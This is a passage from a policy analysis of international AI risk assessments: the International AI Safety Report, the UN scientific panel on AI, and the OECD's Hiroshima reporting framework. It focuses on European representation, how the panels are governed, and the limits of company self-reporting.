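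Under the rules, the process should be open, but "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Governments can therefore withhold what they know from testing models, and the writers have no right to demand it.

All this makes the report easier for governments to support, because supporting it commits them to little. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that back it. The EU can quote a finding to China or Saudi Arabia, which both have a seat on the panel, but it cannot claim that either government accepted the finding, as it could with an approved IPCC summary.

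### How the writers express uncertainty

The forecast for 2030 shows how the writers deal with a question that experts cannot settle. Bengio and colleagues write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, but they call it "plausible" that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. It might slow if developers run short of data or energy, or accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

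The executive summary gives no probabilities for these three outcomes, whereas the IPCC defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%. A minister who reads that a plateau is plausible cannot tell whether the writers consider it a remote possibility or an even chance. However, any number would have suggested more agreement than exists, while experts who disagree widely can all accept the word "plausible". The full chapter gives more detail, drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

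The interim report had described a split among experts on the same question. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The report also said that experts disagreed about dangers such as AI-enabled attacks and loss of control because they had different expectations about how fast the technology would advance, what society would do to limit the risks and how well those steps would work. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how governments would behave, which no test of a model can resolve.

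Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can *reliably* complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The edition's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers to some tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, since an agent may sometimes finish a long task but be reliable only on shorter ones. But journalists and officials who read only the press release would get a figure several times higher.

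### The panel and the absence of the United States

The second edition's panel has 32 seats. According to Bengio and colleagues on the chair's website, 29 countries and three international organisations nominated its members. The official description, "over 30 countries and international organisations", combines the two groups.

The United States is not among the 29. ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) names Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Department of Commerce, as the American member of the panel for the interim report. In July 2025, the British government still listed an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The American seat must have disappeared from the list between then and February 2026. The report's contributor pages give no reason.

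No country other than the United States left. The July 2025 list had 33 seats, for 30 countries and the same three organisations. Two seats were awaiting a nominee, and Liming Zhu, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, later filled one, according to the Australian government. The US departure raised the EU-27's share of the seats only from 21% to 22%, and wider Europe's from 30% to 31%.

The loss is more serious than it appears from these percentages, because most of the leading developers are American. The US government no longer comments on the draft through a nominee, and no American official has the task of promoting the findings at home. American experts remain as important as before despite their government's absence. US institutions employ 11 of the 33 writers and 11 of the 24 senior advisers, and American companies reviewed the draft.

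The EU's nominee in July 2025 was Juha Heikkilä, adviser for artificial intelligence at the European AI Office. He had already been on the panel for the interim report. The nominees from member states had quite different jobs:

- France sent Guillaume Avrin, its national coordinator for AI, from the government department responsible for business.
- Germany chose Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.
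- Ireland's nominee was Ciarán Seoighe, deputy director general of the public research funder, Research Ireland.
- Italy named Andrea Monti, a legal expert who worked for the undersecretary for digital transformation.
- The Netherlands nominated Haroon Sheikh, a senior research fellow at the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government.
- Spain's choice was Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante.

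Avrin and Heikkilä work on policy for the bodies that nominated them, and their comments may well reflect official positions. Oliver and Krüger run research institutes. The panel's rules do not distinguish between the two kinds of member, so it is unclear whether a comment from "Spain" or "France" expresses a government's view or a scientist's.

### Counting the Europeans

To see who writes and reviews the report, one has to count the people and organisations on the contributor pages of the 2026 edition, because panel seats show only which governments and organisations may comment.

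Each person is counted under the first organisation printed after their name, and each organisation under the country of its main office. Two writers are listed as "independent", and the main office of a third writer's organisation, Telic Research, is unclear. These three writers and a few reviewing organisations that are hard to place are included in the totals but not counted towards any country. As before, wider Europe includes the EU-27 but not Türkiye.

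| Role in the 2026 edition | Total | EU-27 | Wider Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel seats | 32 | 7 (22%) | 10 (31%) |
| Lead writers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chapter leads | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Core writers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Other writers | 24 | 1 (4%) | 11 (46%) |
| *All writers* | *33* | *5 (15%)* | *16 (48%)* |
| Advisers to the chair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 | 3 (10%) | 9 (30%) |
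| Company reviewers | 18 | 1 (6%) | 3 (17%) |
| Secretariat staff | 14 | 0 | 9 (64%) |

About 70 informal reviewers also helped, but they appear without affiliations, so the table omits them.

The United Kingdom accounts for most of the gap between the last two columns. Eleven of the 16 writers in wider Europe work for UK organisations, including the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and several think tanks. All nine European members of the secretariat work for UK AISI.

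Writers from the EU-27 hold three of the five leading posts (the lead writers and chapter leads) but only one of the 24 places in the wider writing group. British writers hold one leading post and ten of those 24 places. Leading writers probably have more influence over the text than people who write single passages, so a headcount probably understates the EU's part in the drafting.

Europe's share of the writers has grown. Of the sixteen people who wrote the interim report, one worked in the EU-27 (at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin), one at the Alan Turing Institute in London and one at ETH Zürich in Switzerland. The EU-27 therefore had 6% of the writers and wider Europe 19%, compared with 15% and 48% in 2026. In such small groups, a few appointments can change the percentages considerably, but one or two people could not account for the increase in wider Europe's share.

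Even if the three writers with no identified country all worked in the EU-27, its share would rise to only 24%, and wider Europe's to only 58%.

The choice of rule affects some individuals more. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, counts as American because the list places her at Stanford University. Clara Neppel, who runs the European office of the engineers' association IEEE in Vienna, also counts as American because IEEE is headquartered in New York. Google DeepMind counts as British, although its owner is American.

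Affiliations also cannot show how much any government influenced the report. An Inria researcher, for example, does not speak for the French government, even though Inria is a public institute. The figures do show where the expertise is and which institutions Bengio drew on.

Domyn, an Italian developer, was the only company from the EU-27 to review the draft. Mistral, the French company usually considered Europe's best hope of competing with American developers, is not on the list of reviewers. The largest American developers were well represented.

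### The contributors based in the EU

Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for digital research, had the broadest role of any writer in the EU. As the two lead writers, she and Stephen Clare, who is independent, shared responsibility for the whole text and directed the team with Bengio and the chapter leads.

Two of the three chapter leads also worked in the EU. Maksym Andriushchenko was at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German centre for machine learning, and Malcolm Murray was at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The third, Ben Bucknall, was at Oxford. Each presumably led one of the report's three numbered chapters, which cover general-purpose AI, its risks and how to manage those risks. The contributor pages do not list which chapter each person led. A reasonable guess is that Murray led the chapter on managing risks, because he specialises in risk management.

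Philip Fox of the KIRA Center was one of the four core writers, and Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University was in the wider writing group. The pages do not identify which passages either of them drafted.

Daniel Privitera, also of the KIRA Center, may have influenced the report's design the most. He was the lead writer of the interim version in 2024. From February to July 2025, he was one of two advisers to the chair during the planning of the second edition, when Bengio had to settle the scope and find the writers. He then stayed on as a consultant. His career on the project shows that people can gain influence through experience with it, without a government nomination.

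Four of the senior advisers worked in the EU: Bernhard Schölkopf at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Gaël Varoquaux at Inria, Fredrik Heintz at Linköping University in Sweden and Susan Leavy at University College Dublin. They reviewed the consolidated draft alongside the panel. Although the Swedish government had no seat on the panel, Heintz gave the country a presence among the advisers.

### Did any European change the text?

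The only public record of a European nominee trying to change the report concerns Ireland. Under the 2024 rules, Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus, and Bengio decides if they fail. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final draft can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Ciarán Seoighe was the only panel member to have his objections printed in the interim report. He thought the report was too negative and might suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken its effect on policymakers. He wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

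There is little sign that these objections changed later editions. In his note on the interim report, Bengio promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, neither of which Seoighe had raised. The second edition has sections on manipulation and human autonomy, which touch on some of Seoighe's concerns, but the interim report had already covered disinformation. No section heading in the second edition refers to human rights, and the scope has narrowed since Seoighe asked for it to be wider. Other readers may have made similar requests, so even if the report had changed as he asked, that would not have proved that he caused it.

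Bengio wrote in 2024 that the panel's perspectives had "broadened and strengthened" the interim report, but he gave no example and named no country. Nominees may have persuaded the writers of many things in private, but the appendix records only dissents, and a member who has persuaded the writers has no reason to ask for one.

The OECD's scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 are the best-documented contribution by an organisation with a seat on the panel. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge them by name and say what they used them for. However, the scenarios reached the report as research, not as a comment from the OECD's nominee.

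The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses, so researchers can see what changes a government asked for and whether it got them. No comparable record for the *International AI Safety Report* seems to be public. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Heikkilä or any other European nominee changed a finding.

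## The United Nations scientific panel as a second source of consensus

In July 2026, governments received a second scientific assessment of AI, this time from a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations had set up. The panel covers far more than frontier AI, and no national government runs its secretariat. Europeans hold about a quarter of the seats.

### How states created the panel

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body on AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The General Assembly took it up in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the details, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process".

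Negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any such channel of influence. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark's delegate said on the EU's behalf that it had consistently put scientific independence first.

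The General Assembly adopted the outcome, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses, and publish one report a year that informs policy without prescribing it. Governments do not approve the findings. This outcome is much closer to what the EU wanted than to what Oweke's bloc asked for, but the EU cannot claim it as its own because other rich countries wanted the same thing.

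An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, and Guterres recommended 40 people. He had to balance expertise, geography and gender, give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation.

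The United States had let the resolution pass, but when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Desmarais (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian member, who has a senior post at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The tally does not include the other 72 UN members.

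Several European governments used the occasion to associate themselves with the panel. Spain offered to host its first in-person meeting, and Estonia was already co-chairing the Global Dialogue with El Salvador. The British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. The resolution had left these matters open because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on them.

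### Counting the Europeans again

The UN list of members gives nationalities and short biographies, so one can count members by nationality and by workplace. The last two rows repeat the figures for the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Group | Total | EU-27 | Wider Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, by nationality | 40 | 10 (25%) | 11 (28%) |
| UN panel, by workplace | 40 | 6 (15%) | 10 (25%) |
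| Safety report writers, by workplace | 33 | 5 (15%) | 16 (48%) |
| Safety report advisory panel, by nominating body | 32 | 7 (22%) | 10 (31%) |

Wider Europe again excludes Türkiye, and here it also excludes Russia. Including both countries would bring the count by nationality to 13. Which country some workplaces belong to is a matter of judgement. As before, Bernhard Schölkopf counts under Germany, although he also teaches in Zürich, and Google DeepMind counts as British.

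Counted by workplace, the EU-27 has the same share of the UN panel as of the safety report's writers, but wider Europe's share falls by about half. The United Kingdom accounts for most of that fall. UK organisations employ 11 of the safety report's writers but only three members of the UN panel, and the panel's only British national is the children's rights researcher Sonia Livingstone. The EU-27 has 14% of the UN's member states but 25% of the panel's seats. Germany is one of only three countries with two members, along with the United States and China.

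The count by nationality makes the EU look better represented than it is, because three of its ten nationals work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Maximilian Nickel of Meta is also the only one of the ten whose official biography mentions frontier AI, although a biography of two or three lines is weak evidence of expertise. The cap on nationalities also does little to limit the presence of American institutions. Only two members are American, but at least nine work for American universities or companies.

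ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, used yet another count, presenting four panel members as a channel for European expertise. One of them, Mennatallah El-Assady, is Egyptian and works in Zürich.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It therefore had about four months, two fewer than Bengio's team had for the interim version of the safety report. At that first meeting Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, called the mandate "intentionally broad", and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

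- the science of AI, recent advances and where they may lead
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the quality of information
- the well-being of people and cultures, including personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how reliable AI is and how organisations and governments manage it.

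The United Nations panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence but may get it too late to act. The "evidence dilemma" in the safety report consists of this risk and the risk of acting too early.

The panel's method may add to the delay. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that members would include a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). This makes the findings hard to dismiss, but it also means the panel could not include a new danger while experts were still divided on it.

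The co-chairs went further in their own statements. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A diplomat who quotes this statement is quoting Bengio in a press release, which has less authority than a finding that 40 people agreed on.

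One finding that directly concerns Europe is that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models or to take a meaningful part in governing them, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel thus places rich countries that lack the means to test these models in the same group as poor countries.

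The UN sent the report to all 193 member states, and the panel presented it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Mila, the co-chairs offered it as a common baseline for governments everywhere. In his speech there, Guterres named four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The next annual report, which should be fuller, is due for the second dialogue in New York in May 2027. In between, panel members can issue shorter briefs on single themes.

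### How the two assessments differ

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | About 30 governments, from the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Selection | Chair appoints the writers | Secretary-General proposes members, General Assembly appoints them |
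| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on the draft | They respond to updates in the General Assembly |
| Secretariat | UK AISI and Mila | UN digital office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Speed | Roughly yearly, with two shorter updates in 2025 | Yearly, with the option of briefs in between |
| Representation | Nominees of 29 countries and three organisations | Members of 37 nationalities |

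Governments have less access to the UN panel's text than to the safety report that Britain commissioned. The European Commission's nominee can read a draft of the safety report and ask for changes. The UN panel has no equivalent seat, so the EU, like everyone else, can only present its views to the co-chairs in New York.

Both bodies work much faster than the organisations they are modelled on. Oweke writes that an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at its counterpart on biodiversity, and that these long cycles allow extensive review. The UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

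Eighteen firms commented on the 2026 safety report as outside reviewers, whereas the UN panel has company employees among its members. Governments in the North and South wanted to protect the panel from big technology firms, yet four members have their main job at an American one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Members must disclose their interests both before and after appointment. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A hostile government could cite such ties against the panel, though they would not prove that anyone altered a finding.

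It would be hard to find 40 leading experts without such links. By 2022 fewer than 20% of people with AI doctorates remained in academia, down from 42% in 2011, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

### One chair for both

Bengio has the final say on the safety report, but on the UN panel he shares the chair and needs broad agreement among the members. Schölkopf and the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir also link the two, since they sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report. The citation list in the 2026 edition also includes Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the panel, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates its secretariat.

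These links make the reports less likely to contradict each other by accident and so give governments an excuse to ignore both. Small discrepancies remain. In February the safety report put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and in July the UN panel gave a figure of over a billion for "conversational AI". The dates and definitions differ, so both figures could be correct.

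Both reports conclude that safeguards lag behind capabilities, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups were unconnected. Bengio led both, so any blind spot of his could affect both reports, and both groups drew on existing research rather than running their own tests.

Still, only about four of the 40 panel members seem to have contributed to the safety report. The other 36 or so bring separate judgement, probably more on health, language or human rights than on loss of control, where many may defer to Bengio.

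### Whether a second assessment helps Europe

A second assessment could reduce Europeans' influence. Regional balance on the UN panel leaves fewer places for countries with many AI specialists, and a minister who can quote the UN may stop reading a report that British officials help to produce. The membership figures support this for the United Kingdom but not for the EU-27. The United Kingdom has gone from running most of a secretariat to having one national among 40 members. The UN report also has to cover farming, schools and much else, so even a European who is influential on the panel has less room for frontier risks.

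On the other hand, findings that Europeans helped to establish may gain acceptance through the UN panel in places where the safety report is not widely accepted. Most UN members have no nominee on the report's advisory panel, and their delegates could reasonably see the report as a project of Britain and its partners. They may be more willing to accept the same conclusion from the UN panel because they had a say in who sits on it.

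This benefit has limits. The United States has no nominee on the safety report's panel and voted against the UN panel. Developing countries supported the UN panel but had wanted it to have closer ties with governments, and China urged the panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The independence that the EU fought for could therefore make the panel less persuasive to the audience it was supposed to win over. Findings that pass through the UN are also not identified as European, so any authority they gain belongs mostly to the UN.

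The wider audience seems worth the few seats the EU gives up. Britain has more to lose because much of its advantage came from being at the centre of the only major assessment.

### Proposals for dividing the work

The Carnegie proposal for two separate reports came from a workshop in July 2024. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that one body could not do everything. Including every country makes a process legitimate but slow. A broad scope attracts more governments but gives them more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects rigour but excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

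Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to copy the IPCC and let governments help shape and approve its reports. They also considered the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists receive data and comments from governments but do not need their approval. They thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries. The General Assembly nevertheless chose something closer to the radiation committee. It adopted the broad subject that Pouget and colleagues recommended and asked for a report every year, but it left out the government involvement that was meant to justify the UN's slower pace.

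They wanted a permanent host for the narrower report on advanced AI and compared three candidates, none of which has taken it over. A network of AI safety institutes would have the expertise but few member countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, would be independent and inclusive but short of secure funding. They considered the OECD arguably more reliable than the network, with a strong record of yearly technical reports, though China could hardly join it as an equal partner.

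Pouget and colleagues also suggested shared advisers, observer seats, and a formal agreement under which the UN would request the independent report as an input. The two bodies share advisers, and Bengio narrowed the safety report's scope partly to complement the UN panel, but no formal agreement between them seems to be public. An agreement may not be essential. The UN drew on the Stern Review on the economics of climate change (2006), which the British government had commissioned, because it was good and relevant.

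Neither assessment has a secure future. The safety report has no announced third edition, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel on its present terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process could survive, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

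## The OECD's work on AI risk and the Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD has permanent staff, a regular budget and committees in which officials from its member states meet throughout the year, so it can continue its work on AI without waiting for the next summit or for a review by the General Assembly. Some of this work resembles the two scientific assessments, because experts judge existing evidence about what AI can do and what could go wrong. The Hiroshima reporting framework instead collects self-reports, so governments learn from it what companies say about their own models.

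### How the OECD gains authority

None of the OECD's agreements on AI are legally binding. The OECD's influence comes mostly from persuading governments to use the same definitions and compare themselves with one another.

In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted a Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for governments and for organisations that build or use AI. The G20 based its own principles on them within weeks. The OECD updated the Recommendation in 2024 to cover generative models such as ChatGPT. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition. Negotiators who share a definition have one less thing to argue about, and the OECD has some influence on every text that copies its wording.

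Comparing countries can put pressure on their governments even when the OECD has no power over them. The first results of its PISA school tests, published in 2001, placed Germany below the average. They caused a public outcry, and the German states reformed their schools. The OECD now has an index that assesses how far countries have put its AI Recommendation into practice. Governments usually supply much of the information for such comparisons and comment on drafts. This makes the results harder for them to dismiss but also gives them a chance to soften the text.

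The EU is not a member of the OECD, but a protocol to the organisation's founding treaty of 1960 lets the European Commission take part in its work. Commission officials sit on the committees, speak there and propose changes to texts, but have no vote in the OECD's governing council. At the start of 2026, 22 of the 38 members were EU states, and the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland brought the total for wider Europe to 26. EU states therefore form a majority in the OECD, unlike in the G7 or the UN, but the OECD normally decides by consensus, so the United States or Japan can block a text.

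Europeans also have influence through particular posts. Juraj Čorba, a Slovak official, has chaired the OECD's working party on AI governance. France and Canada founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that has since merged with the OECD's AI work. However, the OECD's staff write most of the reports, and they answer to all its members.

### Capabilities, incidents and possible futures

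In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities. More than 50 experts helped develop nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, vision and the control of robots. Each scale has five levels, and a system at the fifth would fully match human performance. The experts rated systems using published benchmarks and their own judgement, and ran no new tests. They put the best systems at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving.

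A minister can understand a five-level scale more easily than a list of benchmark scores. But the ratings described systems from late 2024, and models that reason step by step improved quickly in the following months. An official who used the ratings in 2026 would have underestimated the models on the market, particularly their problem solving.

The OECD began its work on incidents by defining two terms. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, the disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Since late 2023 the OECD has run an online monitor that searches the world's news for both, groups articles about the same event and classifies the events. The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a Slovenian service.

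Such a monitor can find only incidents that journalists have reported. If the number of incidents rises, AI may be causing more harm, or journalists may be reporting the harm more often.

In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common form for reporting incidents, so that authorities in different countries could record the same facts about each case. The form has 29 items, seven of them compulsory. Later that year, the European Commission said it wanted its guidance on serious incidents under the AI Act to be consistent with the OECD's work. If other regulators do the same, they could combine their records, which would be considerably better than counting newspaper articles.

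In November 2024, an OECD expert group on AI futures published the ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy measures that its members considered most important. One of the group's co-chairs, Michael Schönstein, worked for the German government. The risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks, a race between developers that leads them to neglect safety, and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. The list reflects the concerns of well-informed people but does not establish how likely each risk is. As part of the same line of work, the OECD produced scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, which the *International AI Safety Report* used.

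### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI. On 30 October they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by an American civil society group, lists the code's 11 actions. Under the code, developers should identify risks before release and watch for weaknesses afterwards, report publicly on their systems, share information, protect their models, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The code also covers safety research, technical standards, data protection and using AI to address global problems. It does not state how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it.

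In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento gave the OECD the task of monitoring how organisations applied the code. A G7 working group oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, and experts from business, universities and civil society commented on it.

The OECD piloted the draft from July to 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries took part. Four of the countries were EU members (Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain), and two were elsewhere in Europe (Switzerland and the United Kingdom). Italy and France were not among the ten, even though Italy held the G7 presidency.

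The companies that would answer the framework's questions also had some influence on them. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" when it helped the G7 develop the framework. This probably made the questions more practical. It may also help explain why answering them requires companies to disclose little they would rather keep private.

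The OECD opened the framework to submissions on 7 February 2025, in connection with the Paris summit. The first companies to promise a report were all American or Japanese, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

The G7 called all this "monitoring", which is generous for a framework that includes neither audits nor evaluations.

### What organisations submit and what the OECD checks

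The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American research organisations, summarise them as follows:

| Section | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How it finds and tests for risks, and what it learns from incidents |
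| Risk management and information security | How it deals with security weaknesses and privacy incidents |
| Transparency reporting | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits |
| Organisational governance | Who is responsible for risk, and how it manages incidents |
| Content authentication | How users can tell that content comes from AI |
| Research and investment | What it does to advance safety research |
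| Human and global interests | How it tries to spread the benefits of AI |

Most questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open-ended. One question in the opening section, for example, is how an organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development. It mentions "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Another question in the same section, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, allows only "yes" or "no".

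An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in one that has adopted the OECD Recommendation. Organisations in Brazil and India qualify, but those in China do not. Bogen and colleagues found that the rules excluded organisations from 13 countries that had formally declared support for the Hiroshima process. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) are EU members, and it was unclear whether the EU's support for the Recommendation made their companies eligible.

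The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD then checks whether the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions, and has provided working links. It publishes the report in full but does not assess the substance.

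In return, the organisation may appear under the "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that has given inaccurate information or has not reported for more than a year. The threat of removal for inaccuracy is weak because the OECD does not look for inaccuracies. Someone else would have to discover that a company had misdescribed its practices, and for an unreleased model that would usually be an employee or a government with access.

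### One answer from OpenAI

The questionnaire begins with how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. OpenAI answered in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it tracks several categories of risk described in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The company uses a scorecard to rate each model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with a "High" capability score requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

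This shows that OpenAI considers a model's capabilities separately from the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, so a model can have dangerous abilities and still qualify for release. It also shows that the company's self-imposed obligations increase at a certain threshold. A smaller developer could copy this arrangement, and a regulator could ask OpenAI for a particular model's scorecard.

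The answer leaves out most of what a government would want to know before relying on it:

- which tests decide whether a model's capability is "High"
- who judges the results, and whether that person can stop a release
- how much risk may remain when OpenAI considers it "sufficiently" reduced
- what score any actual model received.

Two companies could truthfully give this answer even if one let outside specialists attack its model for weeks and the other ran an automated test overnight.

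Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. OpenAI publishes "system cards" with its models, and these include test results, though they are also self-reports. Its Preparedness Framework is public, but the company can revise it at any time. It published a new version on 15 April 2025, the same day as its report to the OECD.

Anthropic (2025) gave readers even less information in its report, answering the first two questions by referring readers to sections of its website. The answers there may well be good, but Anthropic can edit them, so a reader a year later may be unable to establish what the company said at the time of the report.

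When companies refer to their safety policies in this way, the quality of those policies matters. In a study from the French non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its score suggests. Aviation is also a demanding comparison, since that industry has had much longer to develop its methods. Even so, a reader who consults the policies is unlikely to find detailed commitments in them.

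### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD released a second version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency. Organisations from seven countries had tested it beforehand, according to the OECD (2026).

The first questionnaire was hard to answer for organisations that do not build models themselves. The new version distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications with them and those that only use AI systems, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. The OECD simplified the form mainly to attract small and medium-sized companies, which rarely have a department for such work.

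Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* points out that this makes answers easier to count. The change addresses one complaint about the first version, that nobody could compare a 10-page report with a 60-page one. However, organisations with very different practices can still tick the same box, and the OECD still does not check the content.

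More than 50 organisations had promised to use the new version when it came out. By the end of November 2026, only about 20 of them had done so, although others had filed reports without promising to.

### Who takes part and who does not

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. They came from large American and Japanese companies, a Korean preparatory school and a few very small consultancies. By the end of that year there were 25 reports, and there were still 25 when the second version came out in May 2026. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called this a modest result for an initiative backed by the G7.

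The table uses the country given for each organisation in the OECD's online list as of 30 November 2026. The last two rows cover only reports that use version 2.0.

| Reports | Total | EU-27 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication, spring 2025 | 19 | 3 (16%) | 7 (37%) | 6 (32%) |
| All reports from 2025 | 25 | 4 (16%) | 9 (36%) | 7 (28%) |
| Version 2.0, published 2 October 2026 | 31 | 12 (39%) | 7 (23%) | 6 (19%) |
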